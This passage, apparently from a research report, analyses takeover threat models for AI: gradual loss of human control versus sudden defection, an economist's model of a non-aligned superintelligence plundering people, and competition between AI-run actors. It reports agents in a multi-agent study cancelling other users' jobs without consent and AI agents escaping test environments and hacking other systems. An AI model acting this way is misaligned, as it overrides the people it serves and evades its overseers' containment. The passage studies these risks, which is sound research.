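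Critch's remaining argument was that companies fail to bargain with one another. The two-actor game helps to show how much this adds. The dilemma in that game depends on misalignment. Each actor lost 6 points by dropping oversight because it lost control of its own organisation. If each actor's AI did exactly what the actor wanted, that loss would shrink to almost nothing, except for people who value making decisions for its own sake, and both actors could drop oversight and still get about 50 points each.

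Harm to third parties creates a dilemma that perfect alignment doesn't remove. Suppose ten companies, each with a perfectly aligned AI, can use a process that earns their owner 3 points, but each company's pollution takes half a point from all ten owners. Each AI correctly calculates that its owner gains 2.5 points by going ahead, so it does. If all ten pollute, every owner earns 3 points, loses 5, and ends up 2 points worse off than if nobody had started. Christiano would expect the AIs to foresee this and tell their owners, who could then negotiate. Critch expects such negotiations to succeed for simple aims like raising production but fail for complicated ones like protecting human values.

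Critch thought the production-minded parts of rival societies might cooperate so well that they overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano asked for an example, since a US manufacturer that gave its know-how to a Chinese competitor would earn less and grow more slowly, and competition should weed out such generosity. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less because they negotiate quickly and creatively. They might, but a deal that benefits both companies should also benefit their owners, so the example doesn't show why the owners lose out.

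An aligned system can also be incompetent. One participant imagined a war without any misaligned AI, in which systems on both sides, trying to help, commit themselves to automatic retaliation and persuade their leaders that this is safe. Another participant found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly trust such a poor forecaster with nuclear weapons.

In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures give up control step by step until humanity dies out, and at most about a 3% chance of a single power taking over the world. These were one researcher's guesses, but they contradict the usual assumption that a sudden takeover is the main danger.

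### Owning power and having it

Christiano's question about shareholders came up again in 2025, in a dispute over ownership. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own companies, land and machines, and that aligned AI can invest for them as well as any AI can invest for itself. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, they may not be able to save much, because anyone can make more of them by adding computers, and this competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running them. If they still earned a lot, governments could tax it.

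Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people rather than pass out of human control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. With truthful, superhumanly capable advisers, they would foresee losing power and have strong reasons to prevent it. He guesses that everybody losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

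The opposite view is that owners could keep their titles and lose their influence. In a reply to Davidson, Jan Kulveit gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. It descends from offices that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century, when he had a large say in what they collected and could spend it. The authority still carries the king's title, but he now has next to no say in what it collects or how the money is spent. David Duvenaud, who wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit and others, similarly told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the wealth it created went to other people.

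Some of this history doesn't fit drift well. A comment on Davidson's post recalls that Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, that James II was overthrown, and that later British kings gave up power peacefully after seeing what happened to Louis XVI in France. On this reading, kings lost power to opponents who took it by force or could credibly threaten to, which resembles defection more than drift. The aristocrats' decline is closer to drift, since they kept much of their property while other sources of wealth outgrew it. But both groups lost out to other people who wanted power and knew what to do with it. For humans as a whole to lose out in the same way, the AI systems running their institutions would have to end up in the position of those merchants and members of parliament.

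Kulveit suggests this might happen because institutions will align AI to themselves, not to the people at the top. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, and the officials nominally in charge would then approve whatever it proposed. Or it might serve one person, such as a president, but that would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and citizens and officials would fight it. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice that the AI had stopped serving them and change its goals. He also asked why an AI really aligned with a state wouldn't pursue the state's declared purposes, which include protecting its people.

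Real power that nobody uses is hard to tell from ceremonial power. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. An observer in 1720 might reasonably have thought that the power was intact and that the monarch just agreed with Parliament. Similarly, a majority shareholder whose AI-run company pays good dividends may never find out whether the company would obey an order to shut a profitable division. She could test this by occasionally giving an unwelcome but harmless order, at some cost in profit.

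Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights, and losing property is worse for people who can't work. A worker who earns $40,000 a year and loses savings of $100,000 can start saving again. Someone who lives on the returns from $1 million and can't get a job has no income left if that money disappears. Davidson suggests that governments could give everyone investments and let them draw only the income, so that people wouldn't depend on a yearly decision to support them. But people would still need the state to protect what they own.

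Culture could weaken owners as well. Davidson argues that rich humans will decide which films, news and ideas succeed, because they pay for them. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want in the first place, and points to anonymous social media accounts whose authors have almost no money but influence some very rich readers. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, owners might hand over control willingly. But people own or control the AI systems that produce the culture, so these systems might not all push it in the same direction.

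Losing power need not be bad. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that groups often decline in relative power as economies grow, and that few people regard the decline of the aristocracy as a misfortune. If people's share of the economy fell from 100% to 1% while the economy grew 1,000-fold, they would have ten times as much as before. Davidson goes further and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, is sympathetic to both sides. Research since the 1950s has found that statistical predictions can beat human judgement in some areas, which is a reason to use them more, but he can imagine competition taking this so far that people no longer take part in decisions at all.

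Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is much more pessimistic. He considers loss of control the default even if AI is aligned to its user and developer, because people will voluntarily give it more and more power. He doubts that humanity would survive this for long. He and Davidson disagree about whether people who could keep control would want to.

Davidson's case seems the stronger one for the few people who can give orders to a well-aligned AI and check that it obeys, but it applies much less to everyone else. A worker with no savings, in a state that no longer needs her taxes, could lose her influence whether the winners are fifty boards or a single dictator.

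### Whether rivalry protects people

Even if AI-run actors don't serve people, competition between them might still restrain them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) considers an AI system that is far stronger than any government and places no value on human welfare. It needs zinc that people own to make paperclips. It can take everything at once, or take a moderate amount every year and leave people enough to keep producing.

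In Thompson's model, taking everything yields S in the first year and a smaller amount, s, in every later year. Taking a moderate amount yields T every year. The AI values a gain next year at δ times the same gain now, so a δ close to 1 means that it is patient. It holds back if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, suppose it can get 100 now by taking everything and 20 a year after that, or 50 a year by holding back. The condition is then δ × 80 ≥ 50, so it holds back if δ is at least 0.625. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it doesn't age and can make backup copies.

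Later takings could fall for two reasons. If there are rivals nearby, people can move some of their production to one that takes less. If there is only one AI, it still does better by keeping people productive, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Economists call this an "encompassing interest", an idea from Mancur Olson's work on why a settled ruler plunders less than a passing bandit.

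Thompson adds a defence for people facing an AI that will have only one chance to take from them. They can produce just enough to live on until the AI pays in advance for more, because it can't steal goods that haven't been made. If trading is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery.

All these results depend on people producing something worth taking. In the example, later takings fell from 100 to 20 because people fled or stopped working. Suppose instead that machines could use the same land to produce 60 a year without people. Taking everything would then yield 100 now and 60 a year afterward, which is more than the 50 a year from moderate taking, however patient the AI is. Thompson rules this out by assuming that moderate taking always yields more per year than the AI could get after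 ruining people.

His reason is comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc, but its time is worth more elsewhere, so it gains by leaving the mining to them. This is a sound argument about how to divide work among those who are already there, but it doesn't show that feeding and housing people is the best use of the land and energy they need. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's post observed that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, but that people have had this safety only while the economy needed them. Drift removes the economic need for people in every actor at once.

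Flight to a rival also works only if the rival takes less, and if the actors let people leave and let others in. Thompson lists collusion between the AI systems among the things that could stop people from escaping this way. Drift might make collusion easier by leaving the actors with similar models and aims. Even identical rivals might compete for workers if each wanted more of them, but this again assumes that workers are valuable.

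Rivalry can even make an actor more rapacious, because an actor that may soon lose its territory has less reason to protect future gains. Suppose an AI values a gain next year at 0.95 times the same gain today, but has a 40% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival. Its effective patience is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, below the 0.625 it needs to hold back in the first example. If the chance of losing the territory were 30%, its patience would be about 0.67 and it would hold back. People could therefore be safer from plunder under a stable balance of power than under an unstable one, and a secure monopolist might treat them better than a competitor that fears losing its territory.

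Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for instance by polluting. People might pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer a system that has no use for their work or property.

Even where the model holds, people don't regain control. They survive as taxpayers under what Thompson calls a rational autocrat, or possibly as its slaves, whom it would keep healthy because sick slaves produce less. Rivalry might make the outcome of drift more bearable than that of a defection, without giving people more say in decisions.

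### Many agents, each serving one person

Competition might seem safer if every actor's AI were loyal to its own people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen tested a small version of that arrangement in *Worse Together* (2026). Their 77 scenarios covered four settings where several users had to share something scarce: a computing budget for researchers, a queue for software changes, the calendar of a fully booked clinic, and a group order or booking. For each scenario, they compared a single AI agent serving everyone (the coordinator) with a team of agents, one for each user. They used up to five advanced models, usually with 20 runs per scenario.

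The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when their agents could send each other messages.

| Setting and measure | Model | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue, share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
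| Clinic, urgent and displaced patients both booked, facts spread over several calls | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 93% |
| Clinic, same measure | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 85% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents' conduct explains some of these gaps. In the computing budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. This was rude, but it usually went with higher group scores. In the booking task, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of runs.

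Much of this looks more like bad organisation than a clash of interests, and simple rules helped a lot. In the computing budget task, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when a lead agent was told to put the most valuable jobs first. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. When the order was blocked until an agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 bookings succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply run again. More communication didn't always help. For every model except one, clinic teams that shared notes but couldn't message each other did at least as well as teams that could.

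Paliskara and colleagues measured group results in short office tasks, not who had control, and none of their users was trying to dominate the others. They used AI judges to decide whether agents had obtained consent or made things up, and didn't check those judgements against human ones. The results still count against assuming that a set of loyal agents will automatically produce a good outcome for everyone. They don't favour defection. Although the coordinator looks a little like a single AI that has taken over, it worked for all the users, whereas an AI that wins power for A works for A or for nobody.

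### How far the two ends coincide

Alignment determines how much this difference matters. Suppose AI systems use 90% of an organisation's power as its leaders wish. After symmetric drift, the leaders of A, B and C each have 30% of all power used as they wish. After a successful defection by A, its leaders have 90% used as they wish and the others have none. If the AI systems use only 10% of their power as the leaders wish, then after drift each organisation's leaders have about 3%, and after a defection A's leaders have 10% and the others have none.

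With well-aligned AI, then, drift and defection end in different places. Drift leaves several groups of people with influence, who can disagree, trade and learn from each other's mistakes. They could also put people back into decisions, because AI that serves them would help. For people who own nothing and whose work nobody needs, drift ends much more like defection, unless those who give the AI its orders still answer to them. And groups whose AI serves them well can still harm one another, as the ten polluting companies did.

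If AI is badly misaligned, drift and defection end in nearly the same place for the leaders of every actor, including the one that won. The remaining difference is that drift leaves several AI-run organisations, which might hold each other back or might fight, with people caught in between. Neither seems clearly more likely. People could try to play one organisation against another, but without useful work to offer or AI they can trust, they would have little to bargain with.

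Davidson doubts that AI would stay half-aligned for long. A sufficiently aligned system would help researchers align the next one better, while a sufficiently misaligned one would sabotage the work. He allows that AI might do the research badly without intending harm, because nobody can say precisely what people would want in a complicated world. In that case the actors could spend decades with half-aligned AI, with their leaders getting a little less of what they want each year.

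## Whether slow drift gives anyone a reason to respond

If AI serves an organisation's leaders a little less well each year, no single year may be bad enough to make them act. An open defection by the AI could leave people with just as little control, but it would be much easier to react to.

### What a defection gives the other actors

Suppose one of several rival states announces on 1 March that autonomous AI now runs its air defences. Other governments can compare the state's behaviour before and after that date, and they know whom to threaten with sanctions and what to demand. The state's rivals also have a reason to put resources into a response, because the switch has made them relatively weaker.

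A reason to respond is harder to find when oversight erodes slowly. In the two-actor game, B would probably notice the 10 points of power it loses when A drops oversight all at once. If both loosen oversight in small steps, B loses only about a point with each of A's steps and regains it as soon as it takes the same step. Neither falls far enough behind to have much of a grievance. The people who lose control are inside the two organisations, and many of them take the steps themselves and welcome having less to review.

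The contrast between defection and drift isn't perfect. A defector can hide what it has done, so that its rivals see only a state that has become oddly effective. Drift also includes some changes that happen on a specific date, such as Anthropic's switch to automated review by default in August 2026. But that change came with favourable test results, and a coding tool's default setting is unlikely to alarm foreign governments.

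### Two alarms

Suppose people decide 100% of the important matters in an organisation, and the figure falls by 5 percentage points a year. An alarm set to sound when the figure falls by more than 10 points in a year never sounds. An alarm set to sound when the figure is below 70% sounds in year 7, when it reaches 65%. If the organisation had instead defected, and the figure had dropped from 100% to 10% within a year, both alarms would have sounded within that year.

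Many ordinary checks resemble the first alarm. Annual accounts compare this year's figures with last year's, and a new manager tends to treat whatever she finds when she arrives as normal.

The second alarm works only if people agree on what to measure. A company whose managers approve 97% of an AI system's proposals by reflex could count every approval as a human decision and report 100% human decisions throughout. The RAND metrics are one attempt at a better measure, though they are hard to apply. Even a measure applied honestly might be off by 10 points, which would set off the alarm in year 5 if it read too low and in year 9 if it read too high.

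People also have to agree on a baseline and keep to it. Suppose the alarm sounds when the figure falls more than 30 points below the baseline, which initially means below 70%, but officials reset the baseline to the current level every three years. The figure never falls by more than 15 points between resets, so the alarm never sounds. This can happen without anyone cheating, because updating old baselines is often good practice.

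### Whether people overlook gradual change

People may also fail to notice drift because they compare each step with the one before. They might then accept a result that they would have rejected if it had come all at once. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported experiments that seemed to show this.

In the first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies over 16 rounds. Each photograph came with an estimate of the money in the jar, which participants could approve by signing a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the truth. The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Both groups saw identical estimates from round 11 onwards. Participants who had seen the gradual rise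 approved 52% of these estimates, while those who had seen the jump approved 24%.

The payments put participants in roughly the position of an auditor paid by the client. Approving an estimate earned 4% of its value, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, so someone who cared only about money had a slight reason to approve it.

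A second experiment with 74 people found a similar gap, 43% compared with 12%. Participants then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23, so the slow change may have partly altered what they believed.

These results would fit drift very well, but nobody should rely on them. In February 2025, Bazerman posted about the paper on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report what they know about the data behind their joint papers. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data.

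Related research on people's own misconduct is mixed. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments in which people cheated twice as often when the opportunities started small and grew. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) found the opposite for bribes in four experiments. According to the same association's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, players in a bidding game could invite an official on a private holiday, which guaranteed an advantage in later rounds. Other players could start with a banquet, which gave the advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and add the holiday afterwards. The two routes cost the same overall, but players were much more likely to bribe when they could do it in one step.

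Reeck and Ariely (2025) found in six experiments that repeated dishonest acts can turn into continuous dishonesty, and that this happened less when people focused on how their actions served themselves. If delegation works similarly, making managers write down each decision they hand over might slow them down a little. That is a guess, since the experiments were about cheating.

All of this research concerns conduct that people know to be wrong, usually with a clear right answer, such as the $10 in the jar. But a supermarket buyer who starts checking 20 orders a day instead of 400 breaks no rule, and nobody knows the correct number. The studies of people's own conduct also apply more to the manager who takes the next step than to a rival or regulator who is supposed to notice it. So the psychological evidence that people overlook drift is weak. The example with the two alarms doesn't depend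 on it, because even a perfectly attentive observer would miss the drift by looking only at yearly changes.

### Whether groups act before a threshold they can't locate

Noticing a loss doesn't stop it if every actor waits for the others to go first. Climate negotiators have the same difficulty, which the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied in a laboratory game. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they found that groups almost always cooperated if they knew where a catastrophic threshold lay, even when they didn't know how much damage crossing it would do. Cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain.

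Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty it takes. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could give the group up to ten cheap chips, at 10 cents each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member, whoever had given it. If the group gave too few chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and said how much they would give, but neither was binding.

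The threshold was exactly 150 chips for some groups, while for others the computer drew it at random from a range around 150 after everyone had contributed. Suppose the range is 140 to 160 and the group is about to give 160 chips, enough to be safe. A player who keeps back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses the 5 cents it would have paid her, so she gains 95 cents. The chance of disaster rises by one in twenty, which costs her 75 cents on average, so she keeps the chip. The others can make the same calculation, and the group falls short. If the range is only 145 to 155, a missing chip raises the chance of disaster by one in ten and costs her €1.50 on average, so she gives it. The gain and the cost are equal when the range is about 15.8 chips wide.

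The students behaved much as this calculation predicts.

| Threshold | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. A slightly wider range left almost no chance of success, although the average threshold was the same in every row.

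This result has held up better than the one about pennies. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a longer version of the game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could give up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold was $120, but a 42% chance when they knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

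Some groups started with the wide range but got a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 made no real difference. One that narrowed it to $108–$132 clearly raised contributions, and the chance of avoiding the loss was 61%. With only ten groups for each version, that improvement over 42% was not statistically significant.

Warnings can also reveal that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested the effect of such warnings in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in groups of five. When the groups knew from the start that they had to give 150 of their combined 200 tokens, 64% managed it. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, 28% reached 150. Other groups began with an expected threshold of 100 and learned halfway through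 that it was around 150. They then gave much more, but only 28% of them reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one.

A group could give at most 100 tokens in the second half, so one that had given 55 in the first half needed to give 95 in the second. That required almost every player to give the maximum in almost every remaining round.

Encouragingly, actors may not have to agree on how bad a loss of control over AI would be. But nobody can say, to within 10% or even 50%, how much an organisation can delegate before its people can no longer take the work back. The safe level of delegation may also fall as AI improves, as it does in Huang and Vishnoi's model of fading skill. If that is roughly right, organisations that aim for a level that used to be safe are in the same position as the groups that got the late warning.

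The games differ from AI oversight in important ways. A player who gives a chip gets back only a small part of the benefit, whereas an organisation that keeps its oversight keeps control of its own affairs, so it has a stronger private reason to keep it than a player has to give. Players in the longer games could see exactly what the others had given in each round, but rivals can hardly see each other's oversight. The players also knew there was a threshold, while control might fade smoothly, with no point at which everything is lost.

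There is a similar doubt about tipping points in the climate. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that they are too uncertain and too abstract to trigger action or to serve as goals for governments. A tipping point in human control over organisations is even more abstract. Rivals might do better to negotiate a limit of their own, because they would at least know where it is.

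### The case that slowness helps

Slow change also leaves time to respond. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a takeover by AI, or a coup by people who control AI, may become apparent only when it is too late, and that whoever is behind it will push hard against any resistance. Drift takes years, so people can study it as it happens and will understand it much better than anyone does today. They can also use powerful AI to help them respond, as long as the AI isn't deliberately sabotaging them. He concludes that much of the work on drift can wait.

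Davidson also argues that if everybody is losing control, everybody has a very strong reason to stop it, including the presidents and chief executives who have the most to lose. A coup has at least one supporter, but it is hard to see who would defend an outcome that leaves no human in charge. He thinks these leaders are few enough to coordinate, and that they face the same dilemma repeatedly, which makes lasting cooperation possible.

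In the repeated two-actor game, if A secretly drops oversight, it gains 4 points a year until B finds out and does the same. From then on, A is 6 points a year worse off than if both had kept oversight. If A values each year's points at 90% of the year before, it comes out ahead only if B takes at least nine years to find out. If A is less patient and values them at 80%, five years is enough. A sudden and complete switch is unlikely to stay hidden that long, so repetition should deter it. A series of small steps that look like ordinary management could more plausibly go unnoticed for nine years.

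Time also helps less if people lose the means to respond while they wait. At the rate assumed earlier, the organisation in the alarm example would lose a tenth of its skilled staff each year.

| Year | Decisions people make | Skilled staff who remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 66% |
| 7 | 65% | 48% |
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 14 | 30% | 23% |

Over the years in the table, the motive to act gets stronger while the ability to act gets weaker. In year 4, the organisation could still recover fairly easily, but few people would see the need. By year 14, the need would be obvious, but fewer than a quarter of the people who could do the work unaided would be left. Well-aligned AI could make up for some of this loss by retraining people, which counts in Davidson's favour. But this would help least if the AI had stopped serving people well, which is when they would most need the retraining.

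Davidson also wrote the best story he could think of against his own view. It has about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. People who delegate more to AI get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that AI systems deserve to pursue their own aims or that what happens in 20 years doesn't matter. Most users don't want AI that tells them what they are losing, so companies stop offering it. A minority still uses truthful AI and warns everyone else, who take the warnings as personal attacks. The elites who could stop the process number in the hundreds and distrust one another. They also don't expect to die from it, so they have weaker selfish reasons to act than they would in a war.

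He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Culture often changes radically because older generations die off, and he expects people to live much longer. He also expects power to be in fewer hands than in the story, which would make coordination easier.

Jan Kulveit's reply to Davidson doesn't address slowness, but parts of it weaken the argument from motive. Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control large states and companies, and thinks the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the organisation. If so, a president could understand the problem perfectly and the government could still carry on as before. Kulveit also argues that culture shapes what people want, and that even the richest person in the world can be full of ideas that are bad for him. If that is right, people surrounded by AI-produced culture might not regard the change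 as a loss.

Davidson answered that people who adopt harmful ideas usually lose influence. He expects that those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, those who use it wisely will do well, and others will copy the second group. This is plausible when people use AI differently, but symmetric drift leaves no one to compare with. If every supermarket chain has stopped reading its orders, no careful chain remains whose results could show the others what they have lost. A few organisations that insist on keeping their people in charge could therefore give everyone a reference point, even if they earn less.

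Another co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper gave a more cynical reason in the same discussion. A leader might knowingly accept a deal to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders accept such a deal, others come under pressure to do the same, because they need power now to have any later. Davidson's argument assumes that people who see the loss coming will mind it enough to act, which isn't obvious for a leader who is 70 and expects to die at 90.

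### The case that people will fight back

Davidson's argument relies mainly on leaders, while Jedlička puts more weight on everyone else. In his August 2026 paper, Jedlička notes that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain plenty of feedback, all of which makes matters worse. They leave out feedback that slows a change down, such as job losses causing strikes that lead to new rules.

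The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees the beginnings of something similar today in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to spoil companies' training data, and American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were. People who mistakenly blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management are also just as angry as they would be if AI were the cause.

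People can also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A prediction about AI might instead frighten people into preventing the predicted outcome. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development, and argues that it could come before any great technical breakthrough.

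He also expects countries to respond differently, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. If so, drift would not stay symmetric. A country whose citizens forced it to keep people in charge could fall behind one whose citizens didn't, and its government would then be able to point to a rival and complain about the loss. Resistance in one place could therefore create the kind of visible gap that drift would not otherwise create, as well as pressure to give up the restrictions.

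Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. The direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he accepts that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. A failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, apparently without warning.

A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, shows how that can happen. Suppose 100 people are each willing to protest once enough others are doing so. One needs nobody else, one needs one other protester, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are protesting. Now suppose that the person who needed one other protester needs two instead. The first person protests alone, and nobody joins. The two crowds are so similar that an opinion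 poll could not detect the difference. A long period of calm is therefore poor evidence that people have accepted a change.

But late unrest may be much less likely to succeed than early unrest. Jedlička writes that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolt. By then, a government may also need so few officers and workers that refusals or strikes couldn't stop it.

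People resist losses they can feel. The Luddites fought over their livelihoods and cared little about who made the decisions at the mill. Drift in the wider economy, where AI takes over people's work, would hurt many people and should meet the resistance Jedlička expects. Drift inside an organisation may hurt nobody for years. The supermarket buyer who has stopped reading orders still has her job and salary, and goes home earlier. Critics of the gradual scenarios are probably right about the first kind of drift, but it is much less clear what would make anyone protest against the second.

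### What people reacted to in 2026

Reactions to AI in 2026 give a first, rough test, though public opinion alone doesn't settle much. Jedlička cites surveys about jobs, trust and governance that show a divided public, and experts disagree too. He expects the disagreement to last, partly because so many of those involved have money at stake. But a divided public can still elect politicians who promise to act.

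AI was a prominent issue in the American midterm elections in November, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also found that campaign groups in favour of AI safety did well, that industry groups did poorly, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

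This supports Jedlička in part. Job losses and rising bills build up gradually, and politicians took them up without waiting for a catastrophe. If people lose influence because the economy stops needing their work, then a campaign about jobs also concerns one cause of drift. But each of these issues has victims who can describe what happened to them. A law that protected children from chatbots and households from high bills could pass without changing how many decisions ministries and companies leave to AI.

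Public Citizen and other non-profits went much further on 12 November, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division and asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. This is close to what Jedlička describes, because the plaintiffs are trying to prevent a harm that people expect rather than remedy one that has already happened.

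The suit still needed defendants, and it named five. Drift in thousands of ordinary organisations has no such list of defendants. Winning the suit wouldn't stop that drift either, since organisations could keep handing decisions to the models they already have. A halt would probably slow it, because people have less reason to delegate to AI that isn't improving, and they would have time to learn how to check the AI they have.

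European regulators reacted to something more specific, the disclosure by OpenAI and Anthropic that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests.

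These escapes had all the features of a defection. They happened at a particular time, two known companies were responsible, and the owners of the hacked systems were the victims. The regulator already had a law it could use and began asking questions. That is reassuring about triggers but is little evidence about drift, because an agent that breaks out of a test is doing something its developer didn't want, while the buyer's system places orders exactly as she told it to.

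Incidents might still lead to rules that slow drift. An investigation into two escapes could end with a requirement that people review certain actions by AI agents everywhere. The flash crash of 2010 similarly drew attention to years of gradual automation in the stock market. But the accidents have to come early enough and be frightening enough without being disastrous. Better AI makes such accidents less likely, and if the systems that run ministries and companies rarely fail in public, people will have fewer occasions to ask who is still in charge of them.

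## What happened where rivals automated together

In a few fields, rivals have already handed decisions to machines at about the same time. Stock traders did so over about two decades, the Russian and Ukrainian armies are doing so during their war, and software companies are doing so with coding agents. None of these cases is full symmetric drift, but each gives some evidence on whether the rivals kept their relative positions, how much control people lost, and what, if anything, prompted a response.

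### The race for speed in trading

People on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades in the 1990s. Today nearly all trading is electronic, and high-frequency trading firms use algorithms that place and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) report in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that the change made trading cheaper, and that most of the savings came in the early years. Investors therefore had little reason to want the floor traders back.

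Trading firms race for speed to profit from small, brief differences in price. A share might trade at £10.00 on two exchanges. If its price jumps to £10.02 on the first, any offer still at £10.00 on the second is a bargain. Fast firms rush to buy it while the seller rushes to cancel. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins, even if everybody saw the news at the same instant and uses the same equipment. Each firm gains by being slightly faster than the others, but when they all speed up, the total profit available is no bigger and they have all paid for the equipment. Firms have bought microwave links, undersea cables and even space on the roofs of exchanges. In about ten years, they went from measuring time in thousandths of a second to millionths and sometimes billionths.

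These races don't show up in ordinary market data, which leave out the losers. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the shares of Britain's 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. Among the hundred largest companies, the average share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. About 4% of the time, the loser's message arrived first but was processed second because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

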